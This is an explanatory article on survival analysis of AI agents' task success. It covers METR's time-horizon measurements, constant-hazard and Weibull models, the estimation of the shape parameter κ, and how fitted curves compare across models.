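# Does an AI agent's risk of failure fall as a task goes on? Weibull survival models of task success

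## How task success is measured, and what a failure rate means here

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, and software around it (the scaffold) that lets it take many actions in a row towards a goal. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Several researchers have described this decline with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run before they fail. An agent "survives" a task if it reaches the end without failing. The central quantity is the hazard, which is the rate of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. The hazard might rise during a task because errors accumulate, stay constant, or fall because the start of the task is the riskiest part. Which of these happens affects how well we should expect an agent that can handle one-hour tasks to do on tasks that take a day or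 a month.

Most of the curves in this debate come from the measurements of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems.

### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. It uses 170 tasks from three collections, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. HCAST has 97 tasks that take between one minute and thirty hours, and RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. One of the one-minute tasks is to find a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.

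The length of a task is its human time, *t*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do it. To measure this, METR pays human baseliners, professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. Human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. When a task has no usable human attempt, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in METR's later and larger suite are of this kind.

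Failed human attempts do not count towards human time. Kwa and colleagues left them out partly because many baseliners failed for reasons that do not apply to AI models. They lacked the expertise, or gave up early to move on to work where they expected to earn more. The omission probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed on those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises agents' measured horizons by 28–47%. If the error grows with task length, rather than changing every human time by the same factor, it would alter the shape of the success curve, which analysts use to infer how the hazard changes.

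METR then gives the same tasks to the agents. Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six under the current procedure, and a program scores each attempt, or run, as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. The results of individual runs are public in two releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. In TH1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still few.

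The share of tasks of human time *t* that an agent completes is its success curve, S(t). Kwa and colleagues fit it with a log-logistic curve, which makes the familiar S-shape of a logistic function when the time axis is logarithmic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β sets how sharply success drops. The other parameter, *h*, is the 50% horizon, the human time at which the fitted success rate is one half, whatever the slope. With β = 1, an agent succeeds on two thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon and on one third of tasks twice as long. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, and its successor o3 had one of about 110. Agents have since outgrown the suite. METR warns that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR's November 2026 update added far longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable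 Tasks* (2026) reported.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success curve averages over all these tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

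### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

Suppose an observer watches 1,000 runs of the same thirty-minute task and can tell when a run goes irretrievably wrong. The numbers here are invented.

| Minutes into the task | Runs still on course | Failures in the last ten minutes | Share of the runs then on course | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.22 |
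| 20 | 680 | 120 | 15% | 0.39 |
| 30 | 612 | 68 | 10% | 0.49 |

The survival function S(t) is the fraction of runs still on course at time t. In this example it is 0.8 after ten minutes and 0.612 after thirty. The hazard is the rate of failure among the runs still on course, λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), which is the rate at which the surviving fraction shrinks divided by that fraction. Here the hazard averages about 0.022 per minute over the first ten minutes and about 0.011 over the last ten, so it falls by about half.

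The hazard falls only if the share of remaining runs that fail gets smaller, so the falling count of failures is not enough to show it. If 20% of the remaining runs had failed in every ten-minute stretch, the counts would still have fallen from 200 to 160 to 128, because fewer runs were left to fail.

Cumulative hazard, H(t), is the total hazard from the start to time *t*. It determines the probability of survival through S(t) = e^(−H(t)), so the 0.49 in the last row gives a survival probability of e^(−0.49) ≈ 0.61. Half of all runs have failed when the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2, about 0.69. Cumulative hazard is convenient because the value for a whole task is the sum of the values for its parts, whereas survival probabilities must be multiplied.

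### From many tasks to the life of one

An ordinary survival study records when the event being studied happened to each subject or, if the study ended first, that the subject had lasted at least that long (a "censored" case). *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) models AI agents this way, with a completion time for each agent and task and a marker for whether anyone observed it in full. Nobody records when an agent fails in METR's runs, because the scoring program returns only a single result at the end. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have misread the instructions at the start or broken a working program just before submitting it, and the result is the same. Even a person reading the transcript might struggle to say when the run failed. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1 and attributed half of them to premature abandonment, which is hard to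 date to the minute because the agent gives up partway and then submits a nonsensical or unchecked answer.

Time in these models is measured in minutes of a person's work. The agent goes at its own pace and may write in one step a program that a person would build up over an hour. A hazard of 1% per minute therefore means a 1% risk of failure for each minute of human work that the task contains. Even a full log of the agent's actions, with exact times, would not show how many minutes of human work the agent had completed when it went wrong.

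Each task also appears at only one length. METR does not score the first hour of an eight-hour task, so the one-hour point on a success curve comes from one-hour tasks and the eight-hour point from different tasks. Statisticians use the term "current status data" for records in which each subject is checked once, only to see whether the event has already happened. They can recover a survival curve from such records if the subjects checked early and the subjects checked late come from the same population. For agents, this means short and long tasks must be, in effect, the same task stopped at different points.

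Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses the term "prefix assumption" for the assumption that a short task behaves like the opening part of a long one. Under this assumption, an agent's chance of failing a one-hour task equals its chance of going wrong in the first hour of an eight-hour task.

The prefix assumption has to hold even for tasks as different as these two from METR. In one, which takes a person 56 minutes, the agent must write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files. In the other, which takes eight hours, it must speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent passes 70% of tasks like the first and 20% of tasks like the second. Under the prefix assumption, 70 of every 100 runs at the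 eight-hour task are still on course after 56 minutes, and 50 of those fail over the remaining seven hours. The hazard therefore falls by about half, from about 0.0064 per minute in the first 56 minutes to 0.0030 afterwards.

But a person 56 minutes into the eight-hour task is probably still reading the program and finding where it is slow. Nobody has measured how often an agent is still on course at that point. If the true figure were 95%, the hazard would be about 0.0009 per minute early on and 0.0037 later, a fourfold rise. Both accounts fit the same two pass rates. Zhao points out that METR's data can't be used to test the assumption on which the accounts differ, because they never include one task at two lengths.

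The assumption is plausible to some extent, because long software jobs consist largely of the activities that make up short ones, and Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to represent single actions that longer tasks also require. Over a large and varied suite, the assumption might hold roughly on average even if it fails for a given pair of tasks.

Several features of the suite count against it, though. METR wants each task to be coherent and not divisible into independent parts, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems would not make a 1,000-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. The later stages of such work have no obvious counterpart in a short task. The mix of tasks also changes with length. Every task under a minute comes from SWAA, and Kwa and colleagues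 saw a jump in success rates at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI grows with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found almost no growth between 2 and 30 minutes and a steady climb outside that range. If this pattern described an agent's progress through a single task, the agent would run hardly any risk of failing from minute 2 to minute 30, and then the risk would resume. It seems much more likely that the suite's two-minute tasks are hard for their length, or that its thirty-minute tasks are easy for theirs.

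### The constant-hazard model

The simplest survival reading of METR's results came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has one hazard λ that never changes over the course of a task. The cumulative hazard is then λt, and the success curve is exponential:

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

If the failure rate is constant, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as the number of radioactive atoms falls with time, and the 50% horizon is a half-life in the strict sense. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50% chance of getting through the next hour's worth of work, whether it has just started or has already completed five hours' worth. Only an exponential survival curve has this property.

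Ord expects such a curve because a task may be a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. If the subtasks are equally long and the agent fails each with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of completing all *N* is the single-subtask success rate raised to the power *N*, which is exponential decline. The subtasks can differ in length, provided that the chance of completing them all depends only on their total human time. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, a ten-minute subtask has a success probability of 0.891, and six of them give 0.891⁶ = 0.5. A twenty-minute subtask followed by forty one-minute subtasks also gives 0.5.

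Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake; an agent that writes a faulty line can usually find it and rewrite it. Failing a subtask must therefore mean making an error that the agent never repairs. Because the curve appeared to fit, Ord inferred that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, because S(2t) = e^(−2λt) = S(t)². An agent that completes 90% of tasks of a certain length should complete 81% of tasks twice as long. Ord used this to explain why an agent's ability to do a day's work doesn't mean it can do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's part right, it has a 25% chance of getting both right.

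The model also determines every other horizon once the 50% horizon is known. Setting e^(−λt) equal to a required success rate *p* gives t = −ln p / λ, and dividing by the half-life, ln 2 / λ, gives the ratio ln p / ln 0.5. Because λ cancels, the ratio is the same for every agent. The last column below gives Ord's rounded estimate of how long a stricter horizon takes to reach the 50% horizon's current length if horizons double every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues had found.

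| Required success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | With a half-life of 59 minutes | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes | about 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds | about 4 years |

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a measured 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. That is fair for one agent. But across all their agents, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate would make them only 3.1 times shorter. A difference in the same direction across the whole group is harder to attribute to noise, although the agents were tested on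 the same tasks and so shared some of the same errors.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against the model. METR takes both horizons from the same two-parameter log-logistic curve, and Thomas Kwa warned in a note for METR that they are not fully independent estimates. When the curve's slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. The comparison of 15 minutes with 19 is therefore between two fitted curves, at a point where they nearly agree. They differ much more on long tasks. At eight times the 50% horizon, the exponential curve predicts a success rate of 0.4% and the log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 11%. For the best agents of early 2025, that meant tasks of about eight hours, and the suite then had only 14 of those. The 99% prediction cannot be tested in practice. Kwa estimated that measuring the 99% horizon would take about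 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

The 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days. Ord counted this in favour of the constant-hazard model, because if the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in that time. But the same would happen with any success curve that keeps its shape as the horizon grows, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task.

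Ord compared exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard, with METR's data for six agents. They fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and about as well overall as the log-logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He therefore proposed a constant hazard as a default from which to measure departures, without claiming it was exact, and asked for a formal statistical comparison. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he had changed his mind about the default. Testing for a constant hazard requires a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case and lets the hazard rise or fall.

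## The Weibull curve and its shape parameter

The usual choice is the Weibull curve, which adds one exponent, the shape parameter κ (kappa), to the constant-hazard curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When *t* equals the 50% horizon *h*, t/h is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The success rate at the horizon is therefore one half for any value of κ, and the shape changes the curve only on either side of that point. With κ = 1, the formula reduces to Ord's exponential.

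Engineers use the Weibull curve mainly because it fits many kinds of failure data. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also gives a theoretical argument for it. If an item contains many similar parts and breaks when the first one fails, its lifetime tends towards a Weibull distribution. An AI agent's run might resemble such an item if a single irreparable error makes it fail. But the argument assumes that the parts are alike and fail independently, and it doesn't predict the value of κ. For AI agents, the main reason to use the curve is that it is the simplest extension of the exponential in which the hazard can change.

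### From the curve to the hazard

The cumulative hazard is −ln S(t), which here gives

H(t) = ln 2 · (t/h)^κ

The hazard is the rate at which this total grows:

λ(t) = κ · (ln 2 / h) · (t/h)^(κ−1)

For a given agent, only *t* varies, so the hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1). It falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Doubling *t* multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), which is about 0.76 at κ = 0.6 and 0.65 at κ = 0.37. At κ = 0.6, the hazard therefore drops by about a quarter from minute 1 to minute 2, and by the same fraction from hour 10 to hour 20.

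The shape parameter κ is the ratio of the current hazard to the average hazard since the start, H(t)/t. If κ = 0.6, an agent's hazard at any point in the task is 60% of its average up to then.

Parts that wear out are a familiar example of κ above 1. In one of NIST's examples, a car fuel pump has a shape parameter of 1.5, so its hazard is multiplied by 1.41 each time its hours of use double. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail in the first five years, and about 48% of the remaining pumps fail in the next five.

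Radioactive decay has a constant hazard, so its κ is 1. Early faults produce a κ below 1. For example, some new electronic devices have manufacturing defects and tend to fail in the first weeks or months. After that, mostly sound devices remain, so the failure rate drops. For an agent, misreading the instructions would be an early fault, and confusion from a growing record of its own mistakes would be more like wear.

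Many products have a failure rate that starts high and falls, stays level for most of their working life, and rises at the end. Engineers call this a bathtub curve. A Weibull hazard can't follow it, because it can move in only one direction. If an agent's hazard fell for the first hour of a task and rose after the tenth, a Weibull fit would still give a single κ. When κ is below 1, the formula also can't be literally true at the very start of a task, because the hazard grows without limit as *t* approaches zero. The cumulative hazard still stays finite.

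### Three agents with the same horizon

Three agents could all have a 50% horizon of one hour but different Weibull shape parameters, such as κ = 1, 0.6 and 0.37. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on six-minute tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
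| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on ten-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Chance of finishing a two-hour task after surviving the first hour | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Hazard per minute, six minutes in | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Hazard per minute, ten hours in | 1.2% | 0.28% | 0.10% |
| 99% horizon as a fraction of *h* | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

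For a fixed 50% horizon, a lower κ raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. On ten-hour tasks, the agent with κ = 0.37 succeeds about 200 times as often as the agent with constant hazard. On six-minute tasks, it fails almost four times as often. Ord concludes that a lower κ is not clearly better or worse. Which κ is preferable depends on whether the work consists of long tasks, where an occasional success is valuable, or short ones that have to go right nearly every time.

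The hazards cross much earlier than the success rates. The hazard falls below the constant-hazard agent's at about minute 17 with κ = 0.6 and at about minute 12 with κ = 0.37. By then, both agents have already failed on more runs than the constant-hazard agent, and their success rates take the rest of the hour to catch up.

The rows on success rates describe tasks of different lengths, so METR can check them directly by counting passes. The row on finishing a two-hour task gives the success rate on two-hour tasks divided by the success rate on one-hour tasks. This ratio is the chance of getting through the second hour only if the prefix assumption holds. The two hazard rows depend on the same assumption if we use them to describe the risk of failure within a single task.

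### Horizons at other success rates

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

t_p = h · (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

When κ = 1, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same as in the constant-hazard model. A lower κ raises that ratio to a higher power, which makes the 80% horizon a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. The three agents have 80% horizons of about 19, 9 and 3 minutes. The order reverses for tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and the agents' success rates fall to 10% at 3.3, 7.4 and 26 hours.

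The formula gives 99% horizons of 52 seconds, 3 seconds and 0.04 seconds. No task takes a skilled person as little as 0.04 seconds, and the shortest in METR's suite take about one second. If the curve held for such short tasks, an agent with κ = 0.37 and a one-hour horizon would therefore not reach 99% on any task.

Small errors in κ also have a large effect on the 99% horizon. With κ of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the 99% horizon is 1/4,760, 1/1,160 and 1/420 of the 50% horizon, respectively, so an error of 0.1 in κ changes the estimate by a factor of about three or four. The same error changes the 80% horizon by less than 50%.

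The formula can also be used to calculate κ from the ratio of any two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to a κ of 0.82 to 0.63. This conversion is rough because those horizons come from log-logistic curves, but it suggests that a Weibull fit to the same results should give a κ somewhat below 1.

### Estimating κ from passes and failures

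Taking logarithms twice turns the Weibull curve into a straight line:

ln(−ln S(t)) = a + κ · ln t, where a = ln(ln 2) − κ · ln h

The slope of the line is the shape parameter κ. For the agent with κ = 0.6, the success rates at six minutes, one hour and ten hours are 84%, 50% and 6%. The double logarithms of these rates are −1.75, −0.37 and 1.02, which rise in equal steps of about 1.38. Each tenfold increase in time adds 2.30 to ln *t*, so the slope is 1.38 divided by 2.30, or 0.6. The fitted line also gives the horizon h, since ln h = (ln(ln 2) − a)/κ, where a is the intercept.

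Drawing this line through METR's results by hand would be awkward, because an agent that passes all six runs of a task has an observed success rate of 1, and the double logarithm of 1 is minus infinity. The results also contain no failure times, a problem engineers also face with devices that work only once, such as airbags. *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022) treats a device that fails its test as having a lifetime shorter than the time at which it was tested, and one that passes as having a longer lifetime. Applied to agents, a failed run at an eight-hour task means that the agent's "lifetime" in human time was less than eight hours, and a successful run means that it was more.

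The analyst then looks for the values of *h* and κ that make the observed results most probable. A success on a task of length *t* has probability S(t) and a failure has probability 1 − S(t). Multiplying these probabilities over all runs gives the likelihood, and in practice analysts maximize its logarithm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses a weighted version:

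log L = Σ wᵢ · [ yᵢ · ln S(tᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − S(tᵢ)) ]

Here tᵢ is the human time of task *i* and yᵢ is the agent's success rate on it. The weight wᵢ is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, a group of similar tasks. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which keeps large groups of near-duplicates from dominating the fit. METR normally uses the log-logistic curve as S(t) in this formula, and only had to replace S(t) to fit a Weibull curve. The calculation is simple because, as *Smooth Transformation Models for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out, a computer can evaluate the Weibull probabilities directly.

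Fitting a Weibull curve to pass-or-fail results is a form of binary regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from other variables. It needs a link function, which converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any real value. The Weibull curve corresponds to the complementary log-log link, which turns a failure probability *q* into ln(−ln(1 − q)). Ordinary statistical software can therefore fit the curve, with pass or fail as the outcome and ln *t* as the predictor. The correspondence is an old result and holds for a wider class of survival models, as *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) explains when applying it to company failures.

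### Which tasks determine the slope

Tasks near the horizon help fix the curve's position but contribute little to the estimate of κ, because every Weibull curve with the same *h* passes through 50% at *h*. The estimate of κ therefore depends mainly on much shorter and much longer tasks, and a few surprising results there can outweigh many ordinary ones.

An agent with a one-hour horizon fails a two-second task about 1 time in 2,600 if κ = 1, 1 in 130 if κ = 0.6 and 1 in 24 if κ = 0.37. One failure is therefore strong evidence for a lower κ. If the horizon stays at one hour, it takes about 400 successes on similar tasks to cancel the evidence that one failure gives for κ = 0.6 over κ = 1. Success on a ten-hour task also favors κ = 0.6 over κ = 1, and it takes about 65 failures on tasks of that length to cancel the evidence from one success.

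Fisher information measures how much a single result can be expected to reveal about a parameter. For an agent with κ = 0.6 and a known horizon, a run gives the most information about κ when the task is about twelve times as long as the horizon. That is nearly three times as much information as a run gives on tasks one thirtieth as long as the horizon, the most informative length among tasks shorter than the horizon. The best tasks for estimating κ would thus be about twelve hours long for an agent with a one-hour horizon and about 144 hours long for an agent with a twelve-hour horizon. METR's TH1.1 release has no tasks longer than thirty hours.

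For the strongest agents in that release, the slope therefore depends heavily on short tasks, where they rarely fail. A large number of these easy runs gives less information than it seems to. NIST warns that precision depends mainly on the number of failures, so a test with 5 failures in 10 items can be more informative than one with 2 in 1,000.

METR tested this sensitivity on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a measured 50% horizon of about twelve hours. It changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be much steeper, and a steeper curve drops sooner after it passes the easy tasks. METR used its log-logistic curve, but a Weibull curve should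 change similarly, because on very short tasks both give a failure probability proportional to a power of *t*.

Failures on easy tasks may also have little to do with the hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a one-hour half-life, but also loses 1% of its runs at every length, perhaps because its software crashes at startup. On the double-logarithm scale, the slope is then 0.21 between two-second and one-minute tasks, and 0.85 between one-minute and one-hour tasks. A Weibull fit would give a κ below 1. This is correct in the sense that there is extra risk at the very start, but the hazard is constant after that. Anyone who used the fitted κ to predict success on ten-hour tasks would therefore be too optimistic. One of METR's alternative models allows for such failures by multiplying the logistic curve's predicted success rate by 0.995.

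Random errors in the human times listed for tasks also tend to make the fitted line flatter and κ lower, because they blur the relation between time and success. If a task that takes twenty minutes is listed as taking one minute, the agent's failures at it look like failures on an easy task. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

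### Two meanings of λ

Authors write the Weibull curve in several ways, and NIST warns that the same letters mean different things in different texts. In work on AI agents, λ is the most confusing letter because it can be either a length of time, which is larger for better agents, or a rate of failure, which is smaller for them. The last column below gives the value of λ for an agent with a one-hour horizon and κ = 0.6, with time in minutes.

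| Form of S(t) | Meaning of λ | 50% horizon | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−(t/λ)^κ) | A scale: the time at which 37% of runs survive | λ · (ln 2)^(1/κ) | 111 |
| e^(−(λt)^κ) | A rate: one divided by that time | (ln 2)^(1/κ) / λ | 0.0090 |
| e^(−λ·t^κ) | A rate whose unit depends on κ | (ln 2 / λ)^(1/κ) | 0.059 |

With κ = 1, the second and third forms are identical and λ is the constant hazard. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) uses λ this way for the exponential distribution, so a larger λ means shorter survival. With any other κ, the hazard changes over time, so λ is no longer the hazard.

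The third form is especially risky for comparing agents, because the ratio between their λ values can depend on the unit of time. If we measure time in hours, all three example agents have λ = 0.69. In minutes, their values are 0.012, 0.059 and 0.15, a thirteenfold spread. A statement that two agents have a similar λ but a different κ therefore means little unless the author also gives the formula and, for this form, the unit of time.

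Hamilton introduces λ as the scale parameter but then calls it the "average hazard or basic error rate" and reports that it is lower for more capable models, which fits a rate. Ord writes that changes in λ shrink the hazard by the same proportion at all times. This holds in every form if κ is fixed, but in the first form λ must rise for the hazard to fall. *On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mixes the two meanings. It computes λ from the 50% horizon as a scale, as in the first row, but later calls it the base hazard rate and says that a lower λ gives a longer horizon, which is the reverse of what its formula gives. The success rates in its tables are still correct because they follow from the formula.

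Notation for the shape also varies. Ord writes *k* for the shape fitted across tasks. Zhao writes κ for that shape and uses *k* for the shape of the hazard within a single task, which can have a different value. Zhao also writes *s* for the scale and uses λ only for a constant hazard.

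## The shapes fitted to AI agents

Most of the κ values cited for AI agents come from Gus Hamilton's January 2026 analysis. Hamilton began with a puzzle from cancer research. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that large animals do not get cancer at a much higher rate than small ones, although they have many more cells in which it could start. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person. If each cell carried the same risk as a human cell, the whale would die of cancer before reaching maturity. Large, long-lived animals have probably evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells, though biologists still debate this explanation.

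Hamilton wanted to know whether more capable agents just fail less at every stage of a task, or whether their risk of failure also falls more steeply as the task goes on. In the Weibull model, the first improvement lengthens the 50% horizon *h* without changing κ, while the second lowers κ.

### Hamilton's results

Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve to each agent's results. He then checked the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which fits all the agents together and assumes their parameters come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for an agent with few informative results towards the average of the others, making it less erratic.

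Every model had a κ below 1, and the leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. He got intervals for these estimates with a bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from the original one, refitting the curve to each and recording how much the estimates varied. He drew individual runs, and reported that drawing whole tasks gave similar intervals.

Drawing whole tasks is safer because an agent's repeated runs at one task mostly succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of runs at different tasks. METR goes further for its own intervals, drawing families of similar tasks first, then tasks, then runs. Neither method allows for errors in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty, the intervals for agents' horizons became 14% wider.

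Hamilton found no relation between κ and how capable a model was, which he thought a little odd. Progress had come from the scale parameter, so newer agents had longer horizons but about the same κ. When κ is fixed, the Weibull hazard at any given minute is proportional to h^(−κ), where h is the horizon. With κ = 0.6, doubling the horizon therefore cuts the hazard by only about a third. Halving the hazard takes a horizon 3.2 times as long, compared with twice as long under a constant hazard.

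Hamilton warned against reading too much into these results. The two parameters are correlated, the data are limited, and the early models fail almost immediately, leaving little data for estimating a shape. He thought the GPT-2 result was probably uninterpretable. He also wrote of "task time/difficulty" as a single quantity, because longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to be harder and the data don't separate the two. He still described the low κ as a sign that models get better over the course of a task.

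On 3 February, Hamilton reran the analysis on METR's new TH1.1 release and included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The conclusions barely changed. The scale parameters of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were now close to the human value, but κ was still lower for humans.

### Ord's change of mind

The next day, Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard by default, because every model had a κ significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since the Weibull curve always fits at least as well as the exponential.

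Hamilton's comparison of the two curves covered 14 models. If the true κ were 1 and each estimate were equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance of all 14 falling below 1 would be about 1 in 16,000. But this calculation assumes the estimates are independent, and the models attempted largely the same tasks, with the same human times. A task whose listed time is far too short, or whose scoring program rejects correct answers, can lower the estimated κ for all the models at once. The agreement between models is therefore much stronger evidence against bad luck in individual runs than against a fault in the task suite.

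Ord interprets the values as clustering around 0.6 and changing little over the years. The bottom of Hamilton's range for the leading models is also 0.6.

Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is the pattern that a low κ produces. Before METR added the model's results to its data, Ord had been confident that its κ would be closer to the human value. He was puzzled when it turned out to be similar to other agents', and suggested that the data for any one model might be too noisy.

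That seems likely. METR estimated the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. When Zhao later refitted the TH1.0 data with a somewhat different procedure, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of only 2 hours 12 minutes and an unremarkable slope. METR's published horizons at the time also contained an error, described below, that lengthened strong models' 50% horizons and shortened their 80% horizons, which would have exaggerated the gap that Ord noticed. Hamilton fitted the run data himself, so the error would not have affected his κ unless his own code had a similar one.

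### The Weibull and log-logistic curves compared

METR's log-logistic curve and the Weibull curve each have two parameters:

Log-logistic: S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Weibull: S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

To compare their shapes, we can ask how fast each one drops at the 50% horizon on a logarithmic time axis. The slope of the log-logistic curve there is −β/4, and the slope of the Weibull curve is −κ · (ln 2)/2. They are equal when

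β = 2 ln 2 · κ ≈ 1.39κ

A Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 therefore matches a log-logistic curve with β = 0.83 at the median. The table shows how much the two curves differ away from the median for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 minute | 94% | 97% |
| 6 minutes | 84% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 64% |
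| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 36% |
| 10 hours | 6% | 13% |
| 100 hours | 0.002% | 2% |

Between half an hour and two hours, the curves differ by about one percentage point, which is too little to detect with any realistic number of tasks. The log-logistic curve is higher at both ends, predicting fewer failures on trivial tasks and far more successes on very long ones.

Hamilton objected mainly that the log-logistic curve makes failures on short tasks vanish too quickly, when even the best systems have some background rate of random error. The Weibull curve only partly fixes this, because its failure rate also shrinks to zero on very short tasks, though more slowly (in proportion to t^0.6 in this example, instead of t^0.83). Including a background rate would require a third parameter.

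Neither curve clearly fits the data better. Hamilton compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors curves that make the observed results more probable and penalizes each extra parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the penalty does not affect the comparison. The Weibull did better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for the other seven, while the log-logistic did slightly better in the hierarchical model.

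In March 2026, a note by Alexander Barry for METR tested how well various curves predict results they were not fitted to. Barry removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to an agent's remaining results, and measured the error of its predictions for the missing family. Removing whole families keeps near-copies of the test tasks out of the data used for fitting. He compared METR's standard curve with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, whose error was similar to the standard curve's. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with a single slope for all agents, a result that bears on whether κ varies between agents.

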